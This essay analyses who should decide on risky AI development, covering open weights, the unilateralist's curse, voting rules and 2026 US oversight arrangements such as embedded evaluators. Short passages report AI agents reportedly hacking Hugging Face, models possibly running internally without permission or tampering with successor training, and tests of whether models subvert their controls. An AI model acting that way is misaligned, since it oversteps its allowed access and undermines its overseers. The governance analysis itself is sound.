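# Who should decide on risky AI development: concentrated control, distributed control and the unilateralist's curse

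## The decisions at stake and who makes them now

A few companies and states build the most capable AI systems, and each can, without anyone's permission, take steps that put everyone else at risk. Who should decide on such steps is a central question in AI governance, the study of the rules and institutions around AI. Some writers want a single expert authority to decide, some would leave the decision to foundations and mission-bound boards, and some want voters to make the final decision. Others would spread the technology so widely that nobody controls it. Much of the argument concerns *frontier developers*, organisations such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that build AI systems among the most capable of their time.

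Suppose five frontier developers each have a model that is good at finding security holes in software. Each considers publishing the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. A model with published weights is said to have *open weights*. Anyone can run or change it, and nobody can undo the release. Four of the developers conclude that the model would help attackers more than defenders, and keep it private. The fifth disagrees and publishes, so attackers get such a model despite the other four's caution. The fifth developer may have been right, but it decided for everyone. This is *unilateral action*, a step with large effects on others that one actor can take without anyone else's consent. Well-meaning actors tend to take such steps too often because the most optimistic of them decides. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

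### Steps that are hard to reverse

Publishing weights is the clearest case. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) explains that anyone can then remove the developer's safeguards, and that no method reliably prevented this in 2023. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to add abilities the developer never tested. If a flaw turns up later, the developer can issue a corrected version, but people who want the flaw will keep using the old one. Seger and colleagues grant that open release brings outside scrutiny and reduces the control of a few large firms, but they conclude that developers should keep some highly capable models closed, at least at first. A developer that keeps its weights private can still publish them later, but it can't reverse publication.

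Publishing a research method is also hard to undo, and withholding part of it may achieve little. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) recounts how Google Research described a technique for cloning styles in AI-generated art but withheld the code for fear of misuse. One person rebuilt the technique in 11 days and published the result. Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA only to academic researchers and others it approved case by case, but a week later someone had leaked them. Nobody could rebuild a frontier model from a paper in 11 days, but leaked weights make rebuilding unnecessary.

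Companies can also release a model as a service that runs on their own computers. This is the easiest step to reverse, because they can turn some customers away, filter requests or shut the service down, though a customer who has used the model to write an attack tool keeps the tool. Anthropic limited who could use its model Mythos, offering it only to a small group of trusted partners, such as banks and large technology companies, and adding another 150 organisations in June 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

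Starting a training run can be risky even if the company could delete the model before any outsider uses it. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), some of the most severe risks may arise while the developer is still using the model internally. A model might, for example, start running inside the company without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo tests AI models for such behaviour and has an interest in getting access earlier, but an incident in July 2026 supports its argument. Görgen's *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026) recounts how agents from OpenAI (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing open models. Deleting the model afterwards does not undo the intrusion, and Apollo points out that tests on the finished model could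 not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

Developers also use AI to speed up AI research itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August 2026 that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. If a company told its researchers to stop using such tools, it would still have the better methods and stronger models that the tools had already helped produce. Using AI to speed up research is also the hardest step for outsiders to notice, because nothing is released outside the company.

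### Being able to act and having a say

Calls to "democratise" AI come up in arguments about all of these steps, but the word conflates two things. Capability is *dispersed* when many actors are able to build, run or release powerful AI. A decision is under *democratic authority* when many people have a say, through votes, representatives or assemblies, in what whoever has that capability may do with it. Either can be high while the other is low.

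| | Few people have a say | Many people have a say |
|---|---|---|
| **Few actors are able to act** | Anthropic chooses which organisations may use Mythos | Voters' representatives license a few laboratories to run a high-risk model for the public's benefit |
| **Many actors are able to act** | Stability AI decides to publish its image generator Stable Diffusion, and anyone can then run or modify it | A legislature, after public debate, permits open weights for a class of models and sets rules for everyone who uses them |

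The two examples in the left-hand column are real and the two on the right are hypothetical. Of the four, the release of Stable Diffusion is most often mistaken for democracy. *Democratising AI* reports that Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, defended the release by arguing that only the Vietnamese know what is best for people in Vietnam. The release let people in Vietnam adapt the model to their own purposes, but it did not give them a vote on whether Stability AI should publish it.

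The same paper distinguishes four meanings of "democratising AI". Democratising *use* means making AI systems easy for many people to use. Democratising *development* means helping more people design and build them, as when more than 1,000 volunteers around the world spent a year creating BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. Democratising *profits* means spreading the money AI earns, for instance through a "windfall clause", under which a company binds itself to give away part of its profits in any year when they exceed a large share of world output, such as one per cent. Democratising *governance* means bringing democratic processes into decisions about how people use, develop, share and regulate AI.

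Development in this sense increases the number of actors who can act. So does use, though less, since a company that provides a model as a service can withdraw it. Spreading profits changes neither who can act nor who has a say. Only governance affects who has a say, and it can conflict with the others. If the public wants access to some kinds of system kept narrow, democratic governance requires restrictions that set back democratic development. Seger and colleagues resolve the conflict by putting governance first. On their view, the public might choose wide access, but it might also choose to let designated users run a risky system on everyone's behalf. Their example is an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people besides pharmaceutical researchers would gain from using it, and others could use it to find new toxins, so a public could sensibly restrict the tool and still distribute the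 medicines to anyone who needs them.

In *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, the writer Michael Dickens (2026) makes a related distinction but prefers the other option. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than people, and by "democratizing" it Dickens means that many people have access to AI. Dickens contrasts this with a single dominant AI controlled by a democratic government and with a single AI whose actions people decide by vote. Dickens hopes to protect individual liberty and distrusts both of those arrangements, because a majority that commands such a system could force everyone else to live as it wants. Yet Dickens also wishes that people could vote on whether companies may build unsafe, self-improving superintelligence in the first place. These positions are compatible, because someone can want a collective decision on whether to build a dangerous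 system and still want individuals to hold the power it confers if it is built.

### Who decides as of December 2026

In the United States, developers make nearly all of these decisions. Many have published safety policies that set thresholds. The company names certain dangerous capabilities in advance, tests its models for them, and promises particular safeguards before it goes further with a model that has them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, describes what these policies have in common in a review it updated in December 2025. Outside groups also run tests. Before the launch of GPT-5, they examined the model's capacity for deception and offensive hacking, among other things, but OpenAI describes their work as a supplement to the evaluations under its own policy, the Preparedness Framework. Each developer writes its own thresholds, judges whether a model has crossed them,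 and can rewrite them, so they constrain the developer only as long as it wants them to.

The federal government has arranged to review AI models early but has no power under these arrangements to forbid them. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with a centre in the Commerce Department, which assesses their capabilities and security before release, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. An executive order of 2 June led to a wider, voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. In September a group of policy advocates was still asking the President to publish the framework. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access.

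The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, goes into more detail. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's word for AI of every kind.) The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

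- Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, including whether they break into systems that they should not touch.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these and makes sure that the company acts on them.

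The accord set no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Each is to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The companies made a weaker commitment on the board committees, which they "will aim" to have meet by the same day, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

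Nothing in the accord lets an outsider stop a developer. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that it sets no penalty for missing a deadline. It also sets no date by which the auditors must finish, and Görgen adds that no public authority receives their reports. This may be partly because the industry helped write the text. According to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted it, while Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. The accord says that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time, but for now the only body it mentions that could halt a project is the company's own board, which can overrule the managers.

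Anthropic and OpenAI have also let outside evaluators into their offices. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR "employee-like access", and it promises in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Six METR employees work at Anthropic with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to redact some sensitive findings. It does not publish everything, on the grounds that some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training.

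Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared such evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison because METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke, and because some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges is right about authority, since a bank supervisor has the state behind it and METR does not. But an evaluator with no authority can still change what the public knows. In August, Anthropic stated publicly that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. METR read a longer private version of the statement, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. According to Brinsa, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading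 indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Brinsa also complains that the public got METR's verdict without the evidence for it.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged employee-level access in September, and on 16 November the company named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but judges that the pilot does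 not meet Altman's pledge.

Apollo had secured the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls essential. Within three weeks its head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had reduced the whole assessment to "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. The dispute is too recent to settle, but if Apollo's account is accurate, Apollo may end the four months unable to reach a finding. It can tell the public so, but it cannot make OpenAI widen the access or hold back a model in the meantime.

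That leaves a developer's own managers and board, who can stop its work at any point, and the courts, which can act once harm has occurred. A legal advocacy organisation has sued OpenAI under California's anti-hacking law over the Hugging Face intrusion, and Trump has said that the Justice Department and the FBI will handle any regulatory issues, according to Görgen. Neither route requires a company to ask anyone before it starts a training run or publishes weights. A developer's decision to stop also binds only that developer. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which has not signed the accord, said in April 2026 that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading systems, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported.

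## The unilateralist's curse and the ways to lift it

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) calculated how often the unilateralist's curse leads well-meaning actors to take a harmful step. Their model is a strong reason not to let each actor decide for itself, but it is much less useful for deciding who should make the decision instead.

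### How the model works

Each of N actors can take the step alone, and the step does the same good or harm whoever takes it. Its true value to the world is V*, which is negative if the step does more harm than good. Nobody knows V*, so each actor forms an estimate, equal to V* plus a random error, and takes the step if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent, and F(x) is the probability that an error is below x.

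Suppose that V* is negative. An actor rightly holds back as long as its error is smaller than −V*, because a smaller error cannot lift the estimate above zero. The probability of that is F(−V*). The step stays untaken only if all N actors hold back, which has probability F(−V*)^N. The probability that somebody takes the harmful step is therefore

P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Suppose the five developers who each considered publishing the weights of a model that finds security holes would do harm by publishing them. Let the true value of publication, V*, be −1, and let the developers' errors in estimating it be independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A developer then wrongly favours publication whenever its error is above 1, which happens 15.9% of the time. The chance that at least one of the five publishes is 1 − 0.841^5, or about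 58%.

| Number of actors | Chance that someone takes the harmful step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 29.2% |
| 4 | 49.9% |
| 5 | 57.8% |
| 10 | 82.2% |
| 20 | 96.8% |

The probability first passes 50% with five actors. Bostrom and colleagues write that four are enough, but the exact figure for four is slightly below 50%.

The developers in this example are neither selfish nor biased, since each is too pessimistic as often as it is too optimistic. But a developer that overestimates the harm holds back, as it should have done anyway, while one that underestimates it by enough publishes and so decides the outcome for everyone. If the step is good, the same asymmetry does no damage. With V* at +1, the step doesn't happen only if all five developers are too pessimistic to take it, and the chance of that is about one in 10,000.

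The curse is worst for moderately harmful steps. Five developers would take a step worth −0.5 about 84% of the time, a step worth −2 about 11% of the time, and a step worth −3 less than 1% of the time. The low figures for the worst steps are less reassuring than they look, because V* is measured in units of the actors' typical error. If experts' estimates of a danger differ widely, as they do for the more speculative risks from AI, a catastrophe may be only one or two units below zero.

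The curse also applies, in a milder form, to reversible steps. Bostrom and colleagues point out that undoing mistakes wastes resources, that a mistake may do damage before anyone notices it, and that actors who disagree may keep undoing each other's work.

### Auctions and juries

Economists had already found the same structure in auctions. Engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield described the "winner's curse" in 1971, after noticing that the firm was usually disappointed by the drilling sites it won. According to a book excerpt in Fortune (2025), they reasoned that the firm won only where it bid highest, and it bid highest where its geologists were most optimistic about the oil. The economist Thaler (1988) recommends demonstrating this to students by auctioning a jar of coins. The average bid will very probably be below the value of the coins and the winning bid above it.

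An auction winner who bids too much bears the loss and so has a reason to learn from the mistake. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, the actors are trying to serve the common good, and everyone is harmed when the most optimistic of them is wrong.

The curse has an opposite, in which extra judges help. The French mathematician Condorcet proved his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose voters choose between a right and a wrong answer, each is right with the same probability, above one half, and their votes are independent. Then the probability that the majority is right rises as voters join (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the voters to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. More tosses make it more likely that most of them come out right.

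The five developers meet Condorcet's conditions, because each judges the harmful step correctly 84.1% of the time. If a majority has to approve publication, the chance of a mistake falls from 15.9% with one developer to 6.8% with three and 3.1% with five. If any one of them may publish, with the same error rate for each developer, the chance rises to 40.4% with three and 57.8% with five. A majority vote depends on the middle estimate, which becomes more reliable as developers are added, while unilateral action depends on the highest estimate, which tends to rise as the group grows. When the true value is −1, the highest of five estimates averages about +0.16, so the most optimistic developer will typically think the step is a good one.

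### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*. Anyone who could act alone for the common good should become less likely to do so, by just enough to remove the curse if everyone in that position did the same. The principle still allows people to act, because a group in which nobody ever acts would miss the good steps too. People can follow it in several ways.

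The most obvious way to lift the curse is for the actors to share what they know. If the five developers pool their evidence and act on the average of their estimates, most of the individual errors cancel. The standard deviation of the average is 1 divided by the square root of five, or about 0.45, and the harmful step goes ahead only 1.3% of the time. But the actors may not know who the others are, and sharing the information can itself be dangerous, as when the question is whether to publish a method for making a virus more infectious. People also often still disagree after seeing the same evidence. The economist Robert Aumann proved that ideally rational people cannot disagree if they start from the same assumptions and each knows what the others have concluded, but real people seldom start from the same assumptions.

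An actor that cannot consult the others can still allow for them by raising its threshold for acting. The reasoning comes from auctions, where a careful bidder asks what an oil field is probably worth given that nobody else bid as much, and bids less. A developer can likewise reason that its choice matters only if all the others hold back, which would be evidence that the step is worse than it looks. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold for a simple case in which steps are good as often as bad, and both their true values and the actors' errors in estimating them follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. An actor on its own should act on any estimate above zero. Two actors should each require an estimate above 0.54, and four should each require one above 1.

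With that threshold, at least one of four developers publishes the harmful model 8.8% of the time, down from 49.9%. But the four also miss a step worth +1 about 6% of the time, up from less than 0.1%. Each developer must know roughly how many others there are and how unreliable their judgements are, and must trust them to show the same restraint. If only one of the four raises its threshold, the harmful model is still published 42% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues themselves doubt that people can usually do this calculation. There is a separate dispute over whether fully rational actors would suffer from the curse at all.

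Sometimes the evidence is too coarse for a threshold. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) imagine that each actor sees only a red or a green light, and that green, which signals a good step, is right 75% of the time. Suppose red is equally reliable, there are five actors, and good and bad steps are equally common and equally important. If everyone with a green light acts, a bad step goes ahead 76% of the time. The actors do best if each one who sees green randomly chooses to act about 43% of the time. A bad step then goes ahead 43% of the time, and a good one 86% of the time.

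All of these methods require actors to change their estimates or work out how far to discount them. Bostrom and colleagues also consider rules under which actors keep their own opinions but let someone else decide, which they sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Their simplest example is a rule that only the tallest person able to take the step may decide on it. The rule is deliberately silly, but it works because four of the five developers lose their power to publish, so the harmful step goes ahead 15.9% of the time, the same as if the fifth were the only developer.

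A more practical rule is to defer to existing laws and customs where these prevent people from acting alone. For example, after two published studies raised fears about biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information and take outside advice on them. But most laws apply only within one country. Bostrom and colleagues note that if developers follow their own country's law, the curse returns among governments, because the government with the most favorable view of a step is the most likely to permit it. An American licensing law for frontier models would leave DeepSeek subject only to China's decision.

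If no suitable institution exists, the actors can create a procedure. American microbiologists did this in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) until a conference at Asilomar the next year agreed on guidelines. Actors can also hold a majority vote among everyone able to take the step. If they cannot communicate, each can imagine such a vote and act only if it expects a majority in favour. Imagined votes are less reliable than real ones because people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them. But an imagined vote still restrains an optimist who knows the others are less optimistic.

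The table compares these rules for the five developers. The good step has a value of +1.

| Rule | Harmful step goes ahead | Good step does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| Any one may act, but only on an estimate above about 1.1 | about 8% | about 5% |
| One fixed developer decides | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| A majority decides | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| All act on the pooled estimate | 1.3% | 1.3% |
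| All five must agree | 0.01% | 57.8% |

A sole decider and a majority vote both lift the curse. Under either rule, a risky step needs a single approval that binds everyone, so an optimist who is outvoted or is not the decider cannot take it alone. The curse is therefore an argument against leaving every actor free to decide. Supporters of a single expert authority and supporters of democratic control can both use that argument, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

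The vote's lower error rate is Condorcet's effect, and it depends on the sole decider being no better than the others. If the sole decider's errors were half as large, it would approve the harmful step only 2.3% of the time, slightly less often than the five-way vote. If instead it stood to profit from publication and therefore overestimated its value by 1 on average, it would approve the harmful step half of the time. So the choice between one authority and many voters depends on how much more the authority knows and how far its interests differ from everyone else's. The model assumes equal knowledge and shared aims, so it can't be used to assess either.

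### When any one actor can block

The last row of the table shows the curse in reverse. Suppose a step is good, with a value of +1, but needs the consent of all five actors. Each actor wrongly thinks it harmful 15.9% of the time, so the most pessimistic estimate decides the outcome, and the step fails 57.8% of the time because at least one actor objects. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as a version of the same curse, and under their principle of conformity, actors should also be slower to block a step.

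The United Nations Security Council has this structure, with five permanent members that can each veto a resolution. Bostrom and colleagues grant that many vetoes reflect national interests, but governments also defend them as serving the common good. In 2011 the United States vetoed a draft resolution condemning Israeli settlements in Palestinian territory, arguing that it would hinder peace talks. A single signatory can likewise block a treaty that takes effect only once every signatory has ratified it.

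For AI, a unanimity rule prevents nearly all harmful risk-taking if developers need unanimous consent to take risks, but it leaves the original curse in place if they need it to limit risks. If all five developers have to agree before any of them publishes a dangerous model, the harmful publication almost never happens. If they instead want to ban such publications, and the ban takes effect only if all five sign, any developer that thinks publication would be beneficial will refuse to sign and remain free to publish. The ban then fails 57.8% of the time, just as often as someone would have published without any negotiations.

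### How much agreement to require

A rule can also require two, three or four approvals. Three decades earlier, the economists Sah and Stiglitz had studied this choice in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985; published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986). The paper compared two ways of organising people who sometimes accept bad projects and sometimes reject good ones. In a *polyarchy*, several decision-makers can each approve a project independently, like firms in a market. In a *hierarchy*, a project has to pass one level after another, as in a bureaucracy.

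Suppose that each decision-maker independently approves a given project with probability p. A two-level hierarchy approves it only if both levels do, which has probability p². A two-firm polyarchy approves it if either firm does, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)². The polyarchy's probability is higher by 2p(1 − p), whether the project is good or bad. If the decision-makers are like the developers above, the polyarchy accepts 97.5% of projects worth +1 and 29.2% of projects worth −1, while the hierarchy accepts 70.8% and 2.5%. Polyarchies do better when good projects are common or very valuable, and hierarchies do better when bad projects are common or very harmful.

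Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended this to any number of judges n and any required number of approvals k. The probability that a project passes is the sum, for every j from k to n, of

C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n−j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j judges out of n. If all must approve, the formula reduces to p^n, and if one approval is enough, it reduces to 1 − (1 − p)^n. The second expression is the formula for the unilateralist's curse, with p as the chance that an actor wrongly favours the harmful step.

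The best k depends on how good the judges are and on what is at stake. Sah and Stiglitz summarise the stakes in one number, the expected loss from bad projects divided by the expected gain from good ones:

β = (1 − α)z₂ / (αz₁)

Here α is the share of projects that are good, z₁ is the gain from a good one and z₂ is the loss from a bad one. If β is 1 and the judges are as likely to reject a good project as to accept a bad one, a simple majority is best. The larger β is, the more approvals the group should require.

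For the five developers, the condition that Sah and Stiglitz derive gives definite limits:

| Expected loss from bad steps ÷ expected gain from good ones (β) | Best rule for five developers |
|---|---|
| below 0.0067 | one approval is enough |
| 0.0067 to 0.19 | two approvals |
| 0.19 to 5.3 | three approvals (a majority) |
| 5.3 to 149 | four approvals |
| above 149 | all five, or a complete ban if β is high enough |

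Letting any developer act alone is thus the best rule only if the expected gains are about 149 times the expected losses. That might be true of publishing most scientific papers, but it is hard to believe of publishing a model that can break into computer networks. Requiring unanimity is best only if the expected losses are about 149 times the expected gains. It would be far too strict for an ordinary product launch, but that ratio is plausible for a training run that could end in a permanent loss of human control. People who agree about the mathematics may therefore still want different rules, because some think AI development is mostly beneficial with occasional setbacks and others expect a catastrophe.

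Sah and Stiglitz also consider the work and time needed to make decisions. In a committee, every member evaluates every project. A hierarchy can stop at the first rejection and a polyarchy at the first approval, which saves work but can take longer because the evaluations happen one after another.

### When the actors make the same mistakes

All of these figures depend on the actors' errors being independent, which they rarely are in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a secret ballot does not make votes independent in the sense Condorcet's theorem requires. It stops voters from influencing each other, but they may still have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same methods. Developers that test their models with the same benchmark will all miss a danger that the benchmark misses.

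Suppose that the five developers' errors are perfectly correlated, so that all five always arrive at the same estimate. Then either all of them favour the harmful step or none does. The chance that someone takes it drops from 57.8% to 15.9%, because five identical judges are no more dangerous than one. A vote is no help either, since it is always unanimous. If the errors are partly shared, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two developers, the results are in between:

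| Chance that the harmful step goes ahead | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 57.8% | 41% | 15.9% |
| One fixed developer decides | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| A majority decides | 3.1% | 11% | 15.9% |
| All act on the pooled estimate | 1.3% | 10% | 15.9% |

At a correlation of 0.5, leaving every developer free to act is still much worse than any of the other rules, but the vote has lost most of its advantage over a sole decider. Adding voters would not restore that advantage, because the shared part of their errors never cancels. However many people vote, the majority approves the harmful step at least 7.9% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reaches the same conclusion through a revised jury theorem, in which voters are usually competent but the evidence sometimes misleads all of them. A very large group is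 then right about as often as the evidence supports the right answer.

Bostrom and colleagues note in the 2013 version that some correlation between votes does not harm majority voting. But in one of the models in Kaniovski (2008), adding members to a jury whose votes are positively correlated can make its decisions worse until it reaches a certain size, after which further members help.

So it matters a lot where new judges get their evidence. A sixth developer that runs the same tests as the other five adds hardly any new information, but it is one more actor who could publish the model. An outside evaluator that tests the model differently and cannot publish it adds information without adding to the risk.

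### Who should vote

A majority vote among "the actors" leaves open who gets to vote. Bostrom and colleagues raise this question but say they cannot settle it. They consider giving the vote to those able to take the step, those competent to judge it, or everyone it would affect.

The easiest voters to identify are usually the actors able to take the step. But if three actors are able to take it and two are in favour, it seems wrong to let those two decide when almost all of the millions of other people it would affect are against. Less obviously, such a vote excludes organisations that could have built the dangerous technology but chose not to because they thought it harmful, so the voters are disproportionately optimists. In frontier AI, anyone who declined to start an AI company out of fear of what it might build would have no say in a vote among AI companies.

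Letting only competent people vote avoids that bias, provided that somebody can identify them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adding less competent voters lowers the average quality of the votes but also makes the group more likely to outvote any one person's mistake. Either effect can be larger. If three developers vote on the harmful step, they get it wrong 6.8% of the time. If two people who vote at random join them, the error rate doubles to 13.6%. Yet about 8,700 voters who are each right just 51% of the time would do as well as the five developers, as long as their errors were independent. Voters who get their information from the same few sources don't make independent errors, so the size of such an electorate is a weak argument for its accuracy.

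There are also moral reasons to include everyone affected, which do not depend on accuracy. But Bostrom and colleagues describe a practical difficulty in the 2013 version. If the question is whether to publish a way of making HIV spread through the air, voters cannot learn what they are voting on unless the method is already public. The specialists could instead imagine how informed outsiders would vote, but then the specialists would still be making the real decision. Most decisions about AI are easier in this respect. For example, voters can understand that a model is able to find security holes without seeing the holes.

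It may also make sense to exclude some capable actors from the vote. Suppose that four of five countries agree to abide by a vote, and the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. Voting would give the fifth country influence over the others without limiting its own freedom. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that excluding it may be fairer and may give countries a reason to accept the result. However, the excluded country could still act, and unless somebody can enforce the result, it would take the harmful step 15.9% of the time with V* at −1.

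Finally, a vote confined to those already able to act may strengthen a group that the public would prefer to keep divided. In the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues give the example of mafia bosses who believe their cartel serves the common good. The cartel is fragile if each boss would leave as soon as he thought it best, but if they learn to defer to the majority among themselves, it lasts and everyone else is worse off. Frontier developers that agreed to vote on each other's releases could prevent a dangerous one, but they could also hold back a safe product that threatened their profits.

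## Whether the curse holds for rational actors, real people and the historical record

The figures for the five developers assume that each one acts whenever its own estimate is favourable. A developer that understood the curse would be more careful. If well-meaning actors could avoid the curse by reasoning alone, there would be much less need to take decisions away from them.

### Rational actors

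According to *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, informal discussions of the curse usually leave out that its actors are irrational. The post adapts a model of jury voting that the political economists Feddersen and Pesendorfer published in 1998. In the model, a group of n scientists has found something dangerous, and any one of them can publish it. Publication is equally likely to be good or bad for the world. Each scientist receives a private, independent signal about which it is, and each signal is right with probability p, like the red and green lights in the 2013 version of the curse paper. All the scientists want to publish a good paper and withhold a bad one, and they consider the two mistakes equally serious.

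Suppose every scientist publishes if her signal is favourable and stays silent if it isn't. This arrangement is an *equilibrium* if no scientist could do better by changing her own behaviour while the others kept to theirs. The post proves that it isn't one. If somebody else publishes, a scientist's own choice changes nothing, so she need only consider the case in which all the others stay silent. But they all stay silent only if all n − 1 of them received unfavourable signals. She would then have one favourable signal against n − 1 unfavourable ones, and by Bayes' rule the probability that publication is good would be

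1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^(n−2))

If signals are right 75% of the time, this probability is 25% with three scientists, 3.6% with five and about one in 1.6 million with fifteen. She should therefore keep quiet, even though her own evidence favours publication and the others haven't told her what they think.

The reasoning can't stop there, because the other scientists can follow it too. If they all stay silent whatever their signals, their silence reveals nothing about the paper, and a scientist with a favourable signal would be right to trust it and publish. So neither always following a favourable signal nor always ignoring it is stable. What is stable is for each scientist with a favourable signal to publish with some probability x, and for those with unfavourable signals to stay silent. The value of x has to make her exactly indifferent between publishing and not publishing:

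p × (1 − px)^(n−1) = (1 − p) × (1 − (1 − p)x)^(n−1)

The left side is the chance, if the paper is good, that she gets a favourable signal and everyone else stays silent. The right side is the same chance if the paper is bad. With fifteen scientists and signals that are right 75% of the time, x is about 15%.

| Rule for fifteen scientists | Bad paper appears | Good paper does not appear |
|---|---|---|
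| Everyone follows their own signal | 99% | about one in a billion |
| Everyone plays the mixed equilibrium | 43% | 18% |
| One fixed scientist decides | 25% | 25% |
| A majority decides | 2% | 2% |

In the equilibrium, the chance that a bad paper gets published no longer approaches certainty as the group grows. It is about 43% with either five or fifteen scientists and settles at 42% for very large groups. This is the "absolution" for rational actors described in the post. It is limited, because they now fail to publish almost a fifth of the good papers, which naive scientists would practically never miss. Counting both kinds of mistake, the fifteen are wrong 30% of the time, more often than if they picked any one of them to decide for all.

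Greater caution shifts the scientists' errors from publishing bad papers towards withholding good ones. Suppose publishing a bad paper does enough harm that they want to be 70% sure a paper is good before publishing it. In equilibrium, a bad paper then appears only 12% of the time, but a good one goes unpublished 67% of the time. A majority vote would still get each kind of paper wrong only 2% of the time.

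The problem arises partly because a red or green light carries so little information. The five developers who raised their thresholds had graded estimates, so only the ones with the most favourable evidence acted, and the group made fewer mistakes than a sole decider. Scientists who have only a green light can't tell whose evidence is best, so they have to randomise. Real evidence about an AI model falls between these two cases. A developer usually has more than a yes or a no, but would struggle to put a number on how harmful publication would be.

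The post criticises Bostrom and colleagues for concluding too readily that rationality removes the curse. The sentence it objects to is about actors who know each other's conclusions and therefore agree, and is correct for them. For actors who cannot communicate, Bostrom and colleagues claim only that sufficiently rational ones can manage the problem, and they doubt that people are rational enough. So the two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about how people behave.

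Even the equilibrium's results require the whole group to be rational. If one rational scientist among fourteen naive ones keeps quiet, the chance that a bad paper appears falls only from 98.7% to 98.2%. In another equilibrium, a designated scientist follows her signal and the others never publish. This works better, but the scientists must agree on who she is, and if they could do that, they could probably hold a vote instead.

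### What people do in experiments

The post cites two studies that suggest people are fairly rational. Guarnaschelli and colleagues (2000) found that individual jurors in experiments responded to the subtle strategic effects of a unanimity rule, although the theory predicted the juries' verdicts less well. Hendricks and colleagues (2003) found that firms bidding in US federal auctions allowed for the winner's curse very well.

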